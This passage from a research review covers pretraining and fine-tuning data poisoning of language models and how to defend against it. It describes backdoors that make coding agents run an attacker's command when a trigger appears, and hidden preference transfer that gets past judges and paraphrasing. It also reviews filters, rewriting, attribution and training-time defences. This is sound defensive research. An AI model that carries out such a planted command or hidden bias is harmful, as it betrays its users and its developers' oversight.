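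Several checks suggest that the poison caused the behaviour. Models trained without it never produced the command, even on triggered prompts. The finished poisoned agents also did not produce it on a standard set of terminal tasks. When the researchers removed the rare string from their test prompts, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of attempts. They describe no equivalent check for the other trigger, in which the agent would get the same setup requests with a different company's paths, so it is unclear how narrowly the backdoor responds to the company's name.

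Ordinary tests of ability did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks with poison and 58.3% without. After post-training, the poisoned agents chose the right first word of a terminal command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean agent. They got the whole command right 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% for the clean agent.

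These backdoors survived fairly light post-training, which included about 135,000 fine-tuning examples, some 9,400 preference comparisons about conversational safety, and reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks. Companies that build commercial agents probably do much more, and may include examples of suspicious commands that the agent should refuse. Still, the experiment shows that training an agent to be useful and polite can leave a backdoor intact if the training never exercises it.

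### Why a stated rule lasted longer

All the figures in the table come from poison that states a rule in ordinary prose. The researchers also tried poison that demonstrates the behaviour, as Zhang and colleagues had done. For the cooking assistant, a statement of the rule might be a page of kitchen notes saying that the assistant answers questions about Ghent in verse. A demonstration would be a transcript in which somebody asks about Ghent and gets a rhymed recipe.

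Demonstrations did much worse than stated rules, even though they seem like a more direct way to teach a model. In the largest model after all post-training, the success rate with the path trigger was 3.2% for demonstrations and 92.7% for stated rules. With the rare string, it was 0.0% for demonstrations and 10.5% for stated rules.

The researchers suggest that demonstrations teach a pattern of response, while stated rules teach something more like a belief. Post-training consists largely of conversations in which an assistant behaves well, so it can overwrite a bad pattern of response. But it doesn't usually contradict a supposed fact about which command belongs with which kind of file path, so the model keeps the "fact" and can use it later, in a conversation format that the poison never contained.

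This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. The researchers note that the path trigger worked as well on new paths as on those in the poison (92.0% and 92.2% after supervised fine-tuning), so the model had clearly learned more than a list of paths. But demonstrations, when they worked at all, also worked about equally well on new and familiar paths, so this does not explain why stated rules lasted longer. The stated rules also came in 50 writing styles and the demonstrations in 20, which could account for some of the stated rules' advantage.

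Demonstrations don't always fail. Zhang and colleagues used them to plant a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish, and it survived post-training. Perhaps demonstrations are enough for a crude pattern to survive, while an exact command needs something more.

This makes the poison harder for defenders to find, because a changelog or forum answer that mentions a command doesn't stand out in a collection of web pages the way a fake conversation does.

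### 250 documents or 500,000?

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* used a poison rate of 0.1%, which amounted to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. The attack nearly disappeared with fewer poisoned documents, in tests on the 4-billion-weight model with the rare string and a single run at each level. With 32 attempts per prompt, the success rate was 20.0% at the 0.1% poison rate, 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500.

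The claim that the backdoor persists when only one token in 200,000 is poisoned is based on the last figure, which corresponds to about 20 successes in 32,000 attempts, against none on the same tasks without the trigger. The effect is probably real but very small. The attack did worse with 50,000 documents than with 2,500, which suggests that much of the difference between these runs is chance. With 250 documents, it failed completely at all three sizes.

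The number of poisoned documents is also a poor basis for comparing the two studies, because the documents differed in length. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while those in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* averaged about 200, judging by their number and their share of the corpus. So 250 of the long documents, which reliably produced gibberish, held about 420,000 tokens, nearly as many as the roughly 500,000 in 2,500 of the short ones, which hardly ever produced the attacker's command. Anthropic also points out that an attacker who is sure of getting one web page into the data can simply make the page longer.

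The two studies' results are compatible. Souly and colleagues found that, for a particular payload, the number of poisoned documents needed stays roughly the same as the training set grows. They list whether every payload needs the same number as an open question. The number needed for a payload that runs a command might be in the hundreds of thousands and still not grow with the training set.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* cannot settle whether a backdoor requires a constant number of poisoned documents or a constant share of the training data, because its main models were all trained on the same amount of text with the same amount of poison. In a few extra runs, larger models were trained on more text. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, the success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. This pattern doesn't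 fit a constant number, a constant share or a steady increase with model size. But each figure comes from one run, and repeated runs in the main experiment varied widely, so these results are weak evidence.

It is not surprising that the two payloads need very different amounts of poison. A gibberish backdoor only has to disrupt the model's output. A command has to be correct to the last character, and the agent has to produce it in a format the attacker has never seen, after several rounds of training on other behavior. Souly and colleagues measured their gibberish backdoor before any of that later training.

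The payload must also be something the model can do. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of French and English models whose developers planted two harmless triggers during pretraining, one for switching to French and one for switching to German. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), a study by outside researchers, reports that the German trigger gave inconsistent results in the 8-billion-parameter version and attributes this to how little German the model's training data contained.

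The number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data, probably in part because clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so training on it does little to undo the model's learned response to the trigger. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset any dilution by clean text.

Clean data may even help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning experiments in which a model picks up another model's preference for owls from lists of numbers that the other model generated. Adding clean lists strengthened the preference only when the poisoned examples carried a trigger. Perhaps the clean examples help the model associate the behaviour with the trigger. This is an unusual kind of poison, and the result may not carry over to pretraining, but it is a reason not to rely on diluting a suspicious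 dataset with clean data.

If the attacker wants to make the model worse at everything, the poisoned share of the training text is a more natural measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted larger fractions of the text and measured how much perplexity rose on clean text. The relative rise was roughly C × ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are fitted constants that varied with model size and training length. No trigger separates the poison from the rest of the data, so the bad text works against the good text throughout. The result does not contradict Souly and colleagues', because a model can have a working backdoor and still perform well in general.

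A developer cannot dismiss a few hundred poisoned documents just because they are a tiny share of the data, but it also cannot assume that they are enough for an attacker to take over its agents. Nobody has tested any amount between 250 and 500,000 documents for the most worrying combination, the path trigger in the largest model.

### Larger models and midtraining

Most evidence suggests that larger models are at least as easy to poison as small ones. Souly and colleagues found them equally vulnerable to the same number of poisoned documents, although the larger models were trained on much more clean text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, larger models were more vulnerable when the amounts of poisoned and clean text were both held constant. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites earlier work in which a model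 with 72 billion weights learned hidden backdoors much more easily than one with 1.5 billion.

None of these experiments used a frontier-scale model. The largest model in the command experiment had 4 billion weights, and the largest in the 250-document experiment had 13 billion. *Gaperon*'s developers planted triggers in a model with 24 billion weights, but they did so to give other researchers something to study, not to find the smallest dose that works. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* expects frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as the models it tested, because the attack's success was still rising at 4 billion weights. That is reasonable but still mostly a guess, since it extrapolates from three small models over several orders of magnitude. A frontier model could also be better at recognising that a strange command is dangerous, particularly after much heavier post-training.

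To repeat the command experiment on a model trained on ten trillion tokens, an attacker would need about 50 million documents of the same length if success depends on the poisoned share of the training data, and 500,000 if it depends on the number of poisoned documents. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, a planted comment had about a 4% chance of reaching the training data when the page had a comment section, so the attacker would need over a billion posts in the first case and about 12 million in the second. Even 12 million would be hard to hide, and comments are shorter than the documents in the experiment. An attacker who only wanted the model to produce gibberish might need about 6,000 posts.

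Another unknown is midtraining, a phase many developers now add between pretraining and post-training to give extra weight to high-quality text. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* left this phase out of its pipeline and says that nobody knows how it affects a backdoor. If the high-quality text is clean, midtraining is simply more clean training, which Souly and colleagues' results suggest would weaken a backdoor slowly. But sources that developers trust can also be poisoned. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers often give extra weight to Wikipedia, and that an attacker can poison its periodic copies with well-timed edits. Midtraining would then train the model on the same poison again, shortly before post-training.

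## Screening and rewriting the training data

If a developer removes the poison from the data before training, there is no backdoor to repair later. The developer can try to find and delete the poisoned examples, or rewrite every example in the hope of destroying whatever makes the poison work.

A filter's recall is the share of poisoned examples it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of clean examples it wrongly flags. Suppose the cooking assistant's training data contains 200 rhymed pages about Ghent and 10,000 ordinary pages. A filter that flags 150 of the rhymed pages and 500 of the ordinary ones has a recall of 75% and a false positive rate of 5%.

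### Odd words and language-model judges

The simplest filters look for unusual text. One method counts how often each word appears in the suspect dataset and in a trusted one. If a nonsense word appears in hundreds of suspect examples and never in the trusted ones, the filter flags every example that contains it. More complex anomaly detectors learn a numerical description of normal text and flag the examples that differ most from it. A developer can also have a language model read each example and judge whether it looks suspicious.

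These methods work well on crude poison. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested word counts and a language-model judge on a standard set of backdoor examples whose trigger is a made-up word. Both methods caught every poisoned example. The word counts flagged none of the clean examples, and the judge flagged 6%.

Poison that reads like ordinary data is much harder to catch. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) studies a company that fine-tunes a model on conversations from volunteers. The attacker contributes exchanges in which a user asks for a maths question on a given topic and gets one. After fine-tuning, similar requests make the model reproduce other volunteers' questions, which the company meant to keep private. With 100 such exchanges among 5,040 clean examples, the share of questions the attacker could recover almost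 word for word from one 14-billion-weight model rose from 2.4% to 8.4%. This is a privacy attack, not a backdoor in the usual sense, but it is similarly hard to filter out because every poisoned example is a sensible conversation about maths.

Furukawa and Oprea tested three anomaly detectors on this mixture. They ran each one on the questions alone, the answers alone, and both together, flagging the most unusual 2% each time. Adding a language-model judge made ten settings, five of which caught no poisoned examples. The best detector caught 38.8% of the poisoned examples, or about 38 of the 98 left after the researchers removed duplicates. It also flagged about 65 clean examples, a false positive rate of 1.3%.

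The judge caught 4.1% of the poisoned examples, and only 1.7% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Since about 2% of the data was poisoned, flagging examples at random would have done slightly better. The judge's instructions covered criteria such as relevance, safety and privacy, and a harmless maths question meets all of them.

### Clustering and gradients

Other filters examine an example's effect on a model rather than its wording. As a model processes text, it produces activations, the internal numbers it uses to compute its output. Poisoned examples share a trigger and a payload, so their activations may be similar even when their wording differs. A clustering filter runs every example through a model, groups the examples by their activations and flags a group that looks out of place, often the smallest.

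This can fail in three ways. A handful of poisoned examples may be too few to form a group. If most of the data is poisoned, the smallest group may be the clean one. And if none of the data is poisoned, the algorithm may still split it and discard part of it.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, avoid grouping by giving each example its own score. They calculate the example's gradient, which determines how training on it would adjust the weights, and keep only the part for the model's final layer, where it chooses the next word. This gradient is a large table of numbers. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, breaks the table into a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength. GradSentry takes the 16 strongest patterns and divides each strength by their total, giving 16 shares, p₁ to p₁₆, that add up to 1. The score is the normalised entropy of these shares:

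H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16

If one pattern accounts for the whole adjustment, H is 0. If all 16 are equally strong, H is 1. If four are equally strong and the rest are negligible, H is log 4 / log 16, or 0.5.

Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned examples to score higher than clean ones. A clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does, so a few patterns dominate the adjustment. A poisoned example must teach both the ordinary answer and an unrelated payload, which spreads the adjustment over more patterns. The filter finds the dip between the low-scoring and high-scoring peaks in the distribution of scores and removes every example above it. If there is no clear dip, it removes every example that scores above 0.7.

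GradSentry was tested on four question-and-answer datasets, each with 3,401 to 5,000 examples, of which 10% were poisoned. Each dataset was paired with four kinds of trigger, ranging from rare words to a biblical writing style, for a total of 16 settings. GradSentry caught every poisoned example in all 16, and the attack success rate, which had ranged from 50% to 99.5%, fell to zero. The accuracy scores in the paper imply a false positive rate of under 1% on three of the datasets and 8% to 10% on the fourth.

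The clustering filters in the same comparison were less reliable. CUBE, which groups activations, caught at least 98% of the poison but flagged many more clean examples. GraCeFul, which groups gradients, missed up to 11% of the poison. Both also removed more data than GradSentry when the data contained no poison. GradSentry removed 2.8% of this clean data on average and 10.6% on its worst dataset, while CUBE removed 43% and GraCeFul 48% on their worst datasets.

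GradSentry also kept its perfect recall when the researchers varied the poisoned share from 1% to 90%, and when an attacker who knew the method padded the poison with ordinary text. But every attack used the same payload, a misleading sentence added to the end of a normal answer, and that may be the kind of abrupt change that spreads out a gradient. A payload that fits its context, such as a download command in answer to a request to install software, might be harder to detect. Zhao and colleagues did not test the method on pretraining data, where even 1% would be an enormous amount of poison.

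### Pictures with captions

The most impressive results across many attacks come from *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which filters a different kind of data, pictures paired with text such as captions. The researchers reason that an attacker can make each poisoned pair look normal, but that the pairs must still push the model in the same direction, which should leave traces across the dataset.

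TraceGuard uses existing models to convert each picture and each caption into a list of numbers, so that similar items have similar lists. One measure compares a picture's caption with the captions of the ten most similar pictures. Others count how often a phrase recurs, or test whether deleting a phrase makes a caption fit its picture better. The filter ranks the examples by each measure, looks for those near the top of several rankings, and uses the rankings to decide how many to remove. Using it doesn't require knowing the attack or how much of the data is poisoned.

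Across 19 combinations of attack and dataset, TraceGuard averaged 98.4% recall and a 5.4% false positive rate. The next best filter caught 46.9% of the poison and wrongly removed 23% of the clean data. After training on the filtered data, the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 of the 19 cases. (One of the 19 had barely worked in the first place.)

High recall did not always stop an attack. In one case, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison, but the attack still succeeded 94% of the time, slightly more often than with no filter. Removing all the poison cut the success rate to 1.6%, so the 9% that TraceGuard missed kept the backdoor working.

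Li and colleagues also found weaknesses that the headline figures don't show. TraceGuard missed one attack at all four poisoning levels they tested below 5% of the data. It also removed 5% to 10% of the examples from unpoisoned datasets drawn from one source, and 20% from those drawn from several. The filter would need changes to run on plain text, since several of its measures compare a picture with its caption.

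### From thousands of examples to a billion

To see what such rates would mean for a frontier model, suppose an attacker plants N poisoned documents and the attack fails if no more than k of them remain. A filter with recall r leaves N × (1 − r) documents on average, so the developer needs

r ≥ 1 − k/N

Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents. If we assume that up to 100 can safely remain in the training data, a filter must remove at least 60% of 250 poisoned documents, 96% of 2,500, or 99.98% of 500,000.

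This illustration assumes that 100 documents are harmless whatever the payload, a stricter threshold than some attacks require. In the experiment with agents that run commands, cutting the poison from 500,000 documents to 50,000 nearly eliminated the rare-string backdoor, so 90% recall might have been enough there. The illustration also assumes that the filter misses documents at random, but a filter that misses one page will probably miss others written the same way. An attacker who finds a style that passes can therefore reuse it.

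False alarms are a separate problem. If 250 of a billion documents were poisoned, a filter with TraceGuard's average rates would catch 246 of the poisoned documents (250 × 0.984) and flag about 54 million clean ones (a billion × 0.054). Only about one flagged document in 220,000 would be poisoned. At one minute each, checking all the flagged documents would take one person roughly 450 working years.

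Reviewers might not recognise poisoned data even when they inspect it. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images that had correct labels.

The calculation uses rates from datasets of at most a few hundred thousand pictures, most of them with far more poison than one example in four million. Given TraceGuard's results at poisoning rates below 5%, a recall of 98.4% at one in four million is very optimistic. The 54 million false alarms are a safer guess because they depend on how often the filter flags clean data, though that rate could differ for plain text.

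A developer could skip the review and delete everything the filter flags. Losing 5% of the data is probably acceptable, since the published filters for Dolma 3 already discard more than 90% of pages. But Li and colleagues point out that unusual, legitimate examples can also get extreme scores, and that a filter may remove more from some sources than from others. The developer also would not learn whether anyone had attacked, because the filter flags millions of documents either way.

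Screening is much more manageable for fine-tuning data. At the same rates, screening a dataset of 5,000 examples, 500 of them poisoned, would catch 492 of the poisoned examples and wrongly flag about 240 clean ones. One person could check the flagged examples in a couple of days.

### Rewriting every example

Developers who rewrite all their training data don't have to decide which examples are poisoned. *Be Kind, Rewrite* uses a second language model to rewrite the entire fine-tuning dataset before training. For each example, the system retrieves the most similar entries from a collection of conversations that the developer trusts. It then gives the rewriting model these entries, the original example and an instruction to produce a safe version. This is meant to remove strange triggers and harmful answers.

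The researchers tested rewriting on five known backdoors in four models with 1 billion to 8 billion weights. The backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. On average, rewriting cut the attack success rate from 74.6% to 30.7%. The rate after rewriting ranged from 16.5% to 44.6% across individual models.

The trusted examples helped somewhat. The average rate was 40.2% when the rewriting model had only the safety instruction, and 41.0% with a plain paraphrase. The paper also includes a proof that adding trusted examples makes a safe rewrite more likely, but the proof only compares two ways of rewriting and does not guarantee that either is safe enough.

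In a timed test on the largest model, rewriting raised the total time for preparing the data, training and answering the test prompts from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes. Training on the rewritten data did not worsen the models' average performance across seven standard benchmarks. But for pretraining, the second model would have to write trillions of words, and any mistakes or habits it had would spread through the whole dataset.

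The trusted examples mattered more in a test with no trigger, where 2% of the data taught the models to comply with harmful requests. Plain paraphrasing made no difference to the two Llama models, because a paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning and so preserves the harmful content. One of them complied with 72% of harmful requests without paraphrasing and 73% with it. When trusted examples were used to guide the rewriting, the same model complied with 33%.

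This suggests a weakness in the defence when poison states a false rule in ordinary prose, as in the experiment on agents that run commands. If the rewriting model doesn't recognise that a sentence about installing software is false or dangerous, it might keep the claim in the rewritten text.

### Preferences hidden in harmless text

Some poisoned data may have no suspicious meaning to remove. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model passes a trait to a "student" model through fine-tuning data that seems unrelated to the trait. For example, lists of numbers passed on a preference for owls.

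One explanation is that the teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it writes. If the student started from the same weights, learning to imitate those numbers also moves it towards the teacher's preference. This would explain why, as Draganov and colleagues recount, the effect nearly disappears when the teacher and student come from different model families. The effect would therefore have been of limited use to an attacker, who would need a teacher closely related to the victim's model.

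Draganov and colleagues found a version of the attack that works across model families. They told a teacher model to feel warmly towards a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to answer 52,000 ordinary instructions as briefly as possible. They then deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns associated with the target. A language-model judge that knew about the attack rated each remaining answer three times, and the researchers discarded any in which it detected any favour towards the target. The answers that were left looked like training data for a terse assistant, and a typical one explains what an API is in three words.

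Student models trained on this data picked up the preference anyway, even when teacher and student came from different companies. Draganov and colleagues measured this by asking each student for its favourite in 50 different ways and counting how often it named the target. Models trained on similar data from a neutral teacher almost never named it.

The researchers applied further defences to the finished dataset. In one, a judge with a full description of the attack and its target removed suspicious examples. In another, a different model paraphrased every answer. The table shows how often two students named the target afterwards. For comparison, the third column gives the result of deleting 10% of the examples at random.

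| Student | Target | Random deletion | Informed judge | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

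The informed judge flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, about the rate at which a judge flags clean ones. Draganov and colleagues also trained a classifier on labelled samples of the poison. It sorted examples into five categories (clean, or one of the four targets) with about 30% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Filtering with it stopped the Stalin attack on GPT-4.1 Mini but not the other three.

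Nobody knows exactly what carries the preference. Draganov and colleagues suggest that language models learn similar associations from their pretraining text, so faint habits of wording and framing point to the same target in each model. This would explain why the attack works better with open-ended instructions, which constrain the teacher's wording less. It would also explain why paraphrasing does not remove the signal completely, if some of it lies in what an answer includes rather than how it is phrased.

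They also built a backdoored version, in which a student model favoured Catholicism mainly when the prompt mentioned Reagan. A single teacher model reworded the instructions while told to favour Reagan and, separately, wrote the answers while told to favour Catholicism. The backdoor survived both the informed judge and paraphrasing. The method worked much less well with the two topics swapped, so an attacker cannot freely choose the trigger and payload.

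### Does rewriting work or not?

*Be Kind, Rewrite* presents rewriting as an effective defence, while *Phantom Transfer* lists paraphrasing among the defences that failed. Their measurements differ less than their conclusions. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, plain paraphrasing lowered the average attack success rate from 74.6% to 41.0%, a relative cut of 45%. The average across the eight rows of the table above fell from 58% to 36%, a relative cut of 39%. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions "marginal", although paraphrasing more than halved the rate in four of the eight cases. Both sets of results are consistent with the view that paraphrasing weakens poison but does not reliably remove it.

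The backdoors in *Be Kind, Rewrite* pair a visible trigger with a harmful answer, so the rewriting model has something to recognise and replace. In *Phantom Transfer*, no single answer is harmful, so the rewriting model can't detect the bias and correct it. Nobody has tested the stronger defence, rewriting with trusted examples, on this kind of poisoned data. It might weaken the bias by pulling the answers towards neutral ones, or it might preserve the bias along with the rest of the content.

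The attackers also need different access. In the main experiments of *Phantom Transfer*, the attacker supplied the whole fine-tuning dataset, or half of it in the backdoored version. That much poison could come from a dishonest data contractor or from a compromised model used to generate training data, but not from a stranger posting comments on the web. The share of poisoned examples mattered more than their number, since 2,000 in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors with a rare trigger. In *Phantom Transfer*, clean examples probably counteract the preference, so a developer who mixes data from several independent suppliers should get some protection.

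Draganov and colleagues also tested only a mild payload, changing what a model names as its favourite. They did not test whether hidden signals could teach a model to write faulty code or run a particular command. For now, their results are a strong reason not to treat a clean filter report as proof that a supplier's data is safe, but they are weak evidence that an outsider could use this method to hijack an agent.

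### Searching after a tip-off

Screening is far easier when the developer knows what to look for. Many legitimate pages mention Ghent, so the cooking assistant's developer would do better to search for pages that both name the city and contain verse. A rare string of characters is even easier to screen for, because almost every document containing it will be suspect.

The search also has to cover variations on the trigger, because a search for one exact phrase can miss poison that uses different wording. TraceGuard has the same weakness. It caught all the poison in an attack that relied on a repeated piece of text, but recall fell to 12.7% when Li and colleagues let an attacker who knew the method use two alternative phrasings.

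The developer can also start from a few confirmed poisoned examples and look for others like them. Han and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small pictures in ten categories, with 500 of them poisoned. They gave their system two confirmed poisoned pictures and 20 confirmed clean ones, two from each category. A separate network, trained on other pictures, measures how similar each remaining picture is to these 22. The system calculates a poison score for each picture by a weighted vote in which the most similar pictures count most, and removes any picture that scores at least 0.5.

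The system found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned pictures, on average, in all nine settings where the attack used no trigger. It wrongly removed about 270 to 510 clean pictures, a false positive rate of 1% or less, and the attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. When the researchers picked the clean examples at random instead of evenly across the categories, the system wrongly removed 1,500 to 2,200 pictures.

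The method did less well on harder problems. On a dataset with 200 categories, it found only about half of the 250 poisoned pictures, though this still cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. Against four backdoors with a visual trigger, it reduced the success rate from around 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. Han and colleagues tested only pictures, and text may behave differently. Starting from two rhymed pages about Ghent, the method might find the other rhymed pages, but it could equally pick out innocent poems about Belgium. It would not find a second attack that looked nothing like the first.

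### Tracing a behaviour to its source

Sometimes the developer can reproduce the behaviour but has no poisoned example to start from. Data attribution tries to work backwards from what the model does to the documents that taught it. A common approach compares two gradients. One, g_b, shows how to change the weights to make the unwanted answer more likely. The other, g_d, shows how training on document d changes them. To a first approximation, the document's influence on the answer is

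influence ≈ η × (g_b · g_d)

η is the learning rate, and the dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. If both gradients point the same way, the sum is positive and the document made the answer more likely. For the cooking assistant, the developer would calculate g_b from a rhymed answer about Ghent and then look for the documents with the highest scores.

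Gradient-based attribution could help with cases like DeepSeek R1, where nobody has established whether Pliny's files caused the behaviour or merely described it, but it would give only an estimate. The gradients change during training, so the developer needs checkpoints from the period when the model learned the behaviour. The surest test is to train smaller models with and without the suspected documents and see whether the behaviour disappears when they are removed.

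The calculation also takes a lot of computing time. GradSentry, which computes a gradient for every example, takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per short example on a model with 7 billion weights. At that speed, a billion examples would occupy one processor for 8 to 19 months, or 500 processors for about a day. Web pages are longer and frontier models are much bigger, so the actual computing time would be many times higher. A developer would probably search by keyword first and calculate influence only for the documents found.

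Attribution can also fail to single out poisoned documents when the poison is spread across many of them. According to Li and colleagues' analysis, the effect of a poisoned set depends on how often its pattern occurs and on whether the examples' gradients reinforce each other, so each document may have only a small influence. In *Phantom Transfer*, even a classifier trained on the poison could barely tell individual examples apart. It may be more useful to add up the influence of all documents from each website, contractor or volunteer and check whether any source stands out.

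After a tip-off, a developer can trace poisoned training data only if it has provenance records, which show where each piece of data came from and what happened to it afterwards. Draganov and colleagues recommend using provenance alongside audits of the data and the finished model. A useful record would include the web address or contributor, the date of collection, a hash of the original text, any filtering or rewriting, and the training runs that used it. The developer should also keep the original text of anything it rewrites, because a search for the trigger could otherwise miss documents whose rewritten versions still carry part of the poison.

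Records of who submitted each training example can make up for a mediocre detector. The best detector in Furukawa and Oprea's test caught only 38 of 98 poisoned examples. But if all 98 came from one account, that account would have 38 flagged contributions, while the 65 or so false alarms would probably be spread among many other volunteers. The developer could then remove everything the account had sent, including the 60 poisoned examples the detector missed. An attacker can respond by opening many accounts, though this takes more effort and may leave other traces.

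Records are less helpful when the attacker writes on someone else's page, for example by posting a comment. The web address then leads to an innocent site, and deleting everything from that site would remove a lot of good text while leaving the attacker's comments on other sites. The developer would need to record which part of each page was a comment and, where the site shows it, who posted it.

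After the tip-off, a developer cannot count on reconstructing all this by downloading the pages again, because many will have changed or disappeared, as the pictures did in Carlini and colleagues' study.

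## Changing the training procedure so that poison teaches less

If poison gets past the filters, changing the training procedure may still limit what the model learns from it. Researchers have tried several such changes, nearly all on image classifiers or in small fine-tuning experiments.

### Unlearning what the model learns too quickly

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which measures how far the model's prediction for an example is from the right answer. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) found that the loss falls unusually fast on poisoned examples, since spotting a trigger is easier than telling cats from dogs. The researchers poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 pictures with each of nine attacks in turn. For six of the attacks, the average loss on the poisoned pictures was almost zero after two passes through the data, while the loss on clean pictures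 was still falling steadily.

Deleting the examples with the lowest loss is not enough, because some poisoned pictures keep a high loss and many clean ones reach a low loss if training continues. Li and colleagues therefore widen the gap in loss between clean and poisoned pictures. During the first 20 of 100 passes, whenever the loss on an example falls below 0.5, the training procedure pushes it back up. Clean pictures hover around that level, but the model learns the poisoned ones so quickly that their loss drops below it anyway. The procedure then sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. Against one simple attack, every picture set aside was poisoned, compared with 26% without the threshold.

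After 60 passes of ordinary training to recover accuracy, the last 20 passes adjust the weights to raise, rather than lower, the loss on the 1% of pictures set aside. This breaks the link between the trigger and the attacker's chosen label, even though most of the poisoned pictures are still in the data. Deleting that 1% and retraining from scratch left the attack success rate at 100%, because nine-tenths of the poison remained.

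Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the method reduced the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%. It did worst against triggers that vary from image to image or blend into the background, and the most successful attack still worked 29.8% of the time. The models averaged 84.8% accuracy, compared with 89.1% for ordinary training on clean images, so Li and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they claim that their models perform as well as models trained on clean data. When the data contained no poison, the method lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point.

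These were all image classifiers, and the method would be hard to transfer to pretraining a language model. Developers typically pretrain on most text only once, so they have little opportunity to watch the loss fall on each document. Plenty of harmless text, such as software licences and cookie notices, also has a very low loss. Setting aside 1% of a billion documents would mean unlearning 10 million, nearly all of them legitimate. Fine-tuning is closer to the original experiment, because developers often train on a small dataset several times. But an attacker might design poison that the model learns slowly, a possibility that Li and colleagues leave to future work.

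### Planting harmless backdoors

The developer of the cooking assistant could plant its own backdoors, such as a nonsense word that makes the assistant reply with a string of random words. It would then train the assistant to ignore that word, hoping that the assistant also stops responding to "Ghent". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, call this defensive poisoning. They expect the model to store the attacker's and developer's backdoors in overlapping ways, so that breaking the known ones also breaks the unknown one.

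Kim and Lee fine-tuned four language models with 1 billion to 8 billion weights on 52,000 instructions and answers. They had poisoned 20% of this data to make the models insult the user or refuse without a valid reason. The triggers were a rare word fragment, an inserted sentence, an unusual sentence structure and the style of text rewritten by another model. They then planted four defensive triggers, each in 1% of the data, and paired each one with its own string of random words.

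After this fine-tuning, they trained the models further on 128 clean examples, few enough for a person to check. The loss for this stage was

loss = CE(x, y) − λ log σ(π(y | x_d) / π(y_d | x_d))

Here x is an ordinary instruction and y is its proper answer. x_d is the same instruction with a defensive trigger, and y_d is the random words. CE is the usual training loss, π is the probability that the model gives an answer, and σ is a function that rises with its input and levels off at 1. The second term lowers the loss when the model is more likely to give the proper answer than the random words, despite the trigger. Its weight, λ, was 0.1.

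The average attack success rate for the two largest models, across all triggers and payloads, fell from 77% to about 1% with one answer per prompt. The worst single result was 3.7%. Further training on the same 128 examples without any defensive triggers left the average at 60%.

However, the defence did not fully restore the models' abilities. The 8-billion-weight model followed about 80% of ordinary instructions correctly, roughly the same as before the defence, compared with 90% for a model trained on clean data.

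The defence also depended on choices that a developer would struggle to get right. In a 1.7-billion-weight model trained to insult users, four defensive triggers cut every attack's success rate to 0.5% or less. With six triggers, the attacks succeeded between 38.5% and 97.2% of the time. Kim and Lee suspect that the model had learned to treat anything odd in a prompt as a cue for special behaviour. A developer who does not know the attacker's trigger cannot measure how often the attack succeeds, and so could add too many defensive triggers without noticing. The developer could only test the defence on mock attacks and hope that the real one behaved similarly.

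Some evidence suggests that the backdoors merge. Kim and Lee compared how triggers shifted the model's activations and found that the shifts from the attacker's and defender's triggers overlapped far more than random directions would. But when the attacker's trigger was a rare word fragment paired with insults, a harmless made-up fragment overlapped with it slightly more than the defensive triggers did, so some of the overlap may reflect the model's response to any strange word.

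*P2P* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related method that pairs the planted triggers with safe answers instead of nonsense, so the model learns to answer safely when it sees a trigger. The paper reports that the method works across different tasks and attacks. It too applies to fine-tuning.

Kim and Lee's attacker controlled more than 10,000 fine-tuning examples, which is very different from hiding a few hundred documents in pretraining data. A backdoor that a model learned from stated rules during pretraining might not merge with one that the developer plants months later, and neither study tested whether it does.

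### Splitting the data and taking a vote

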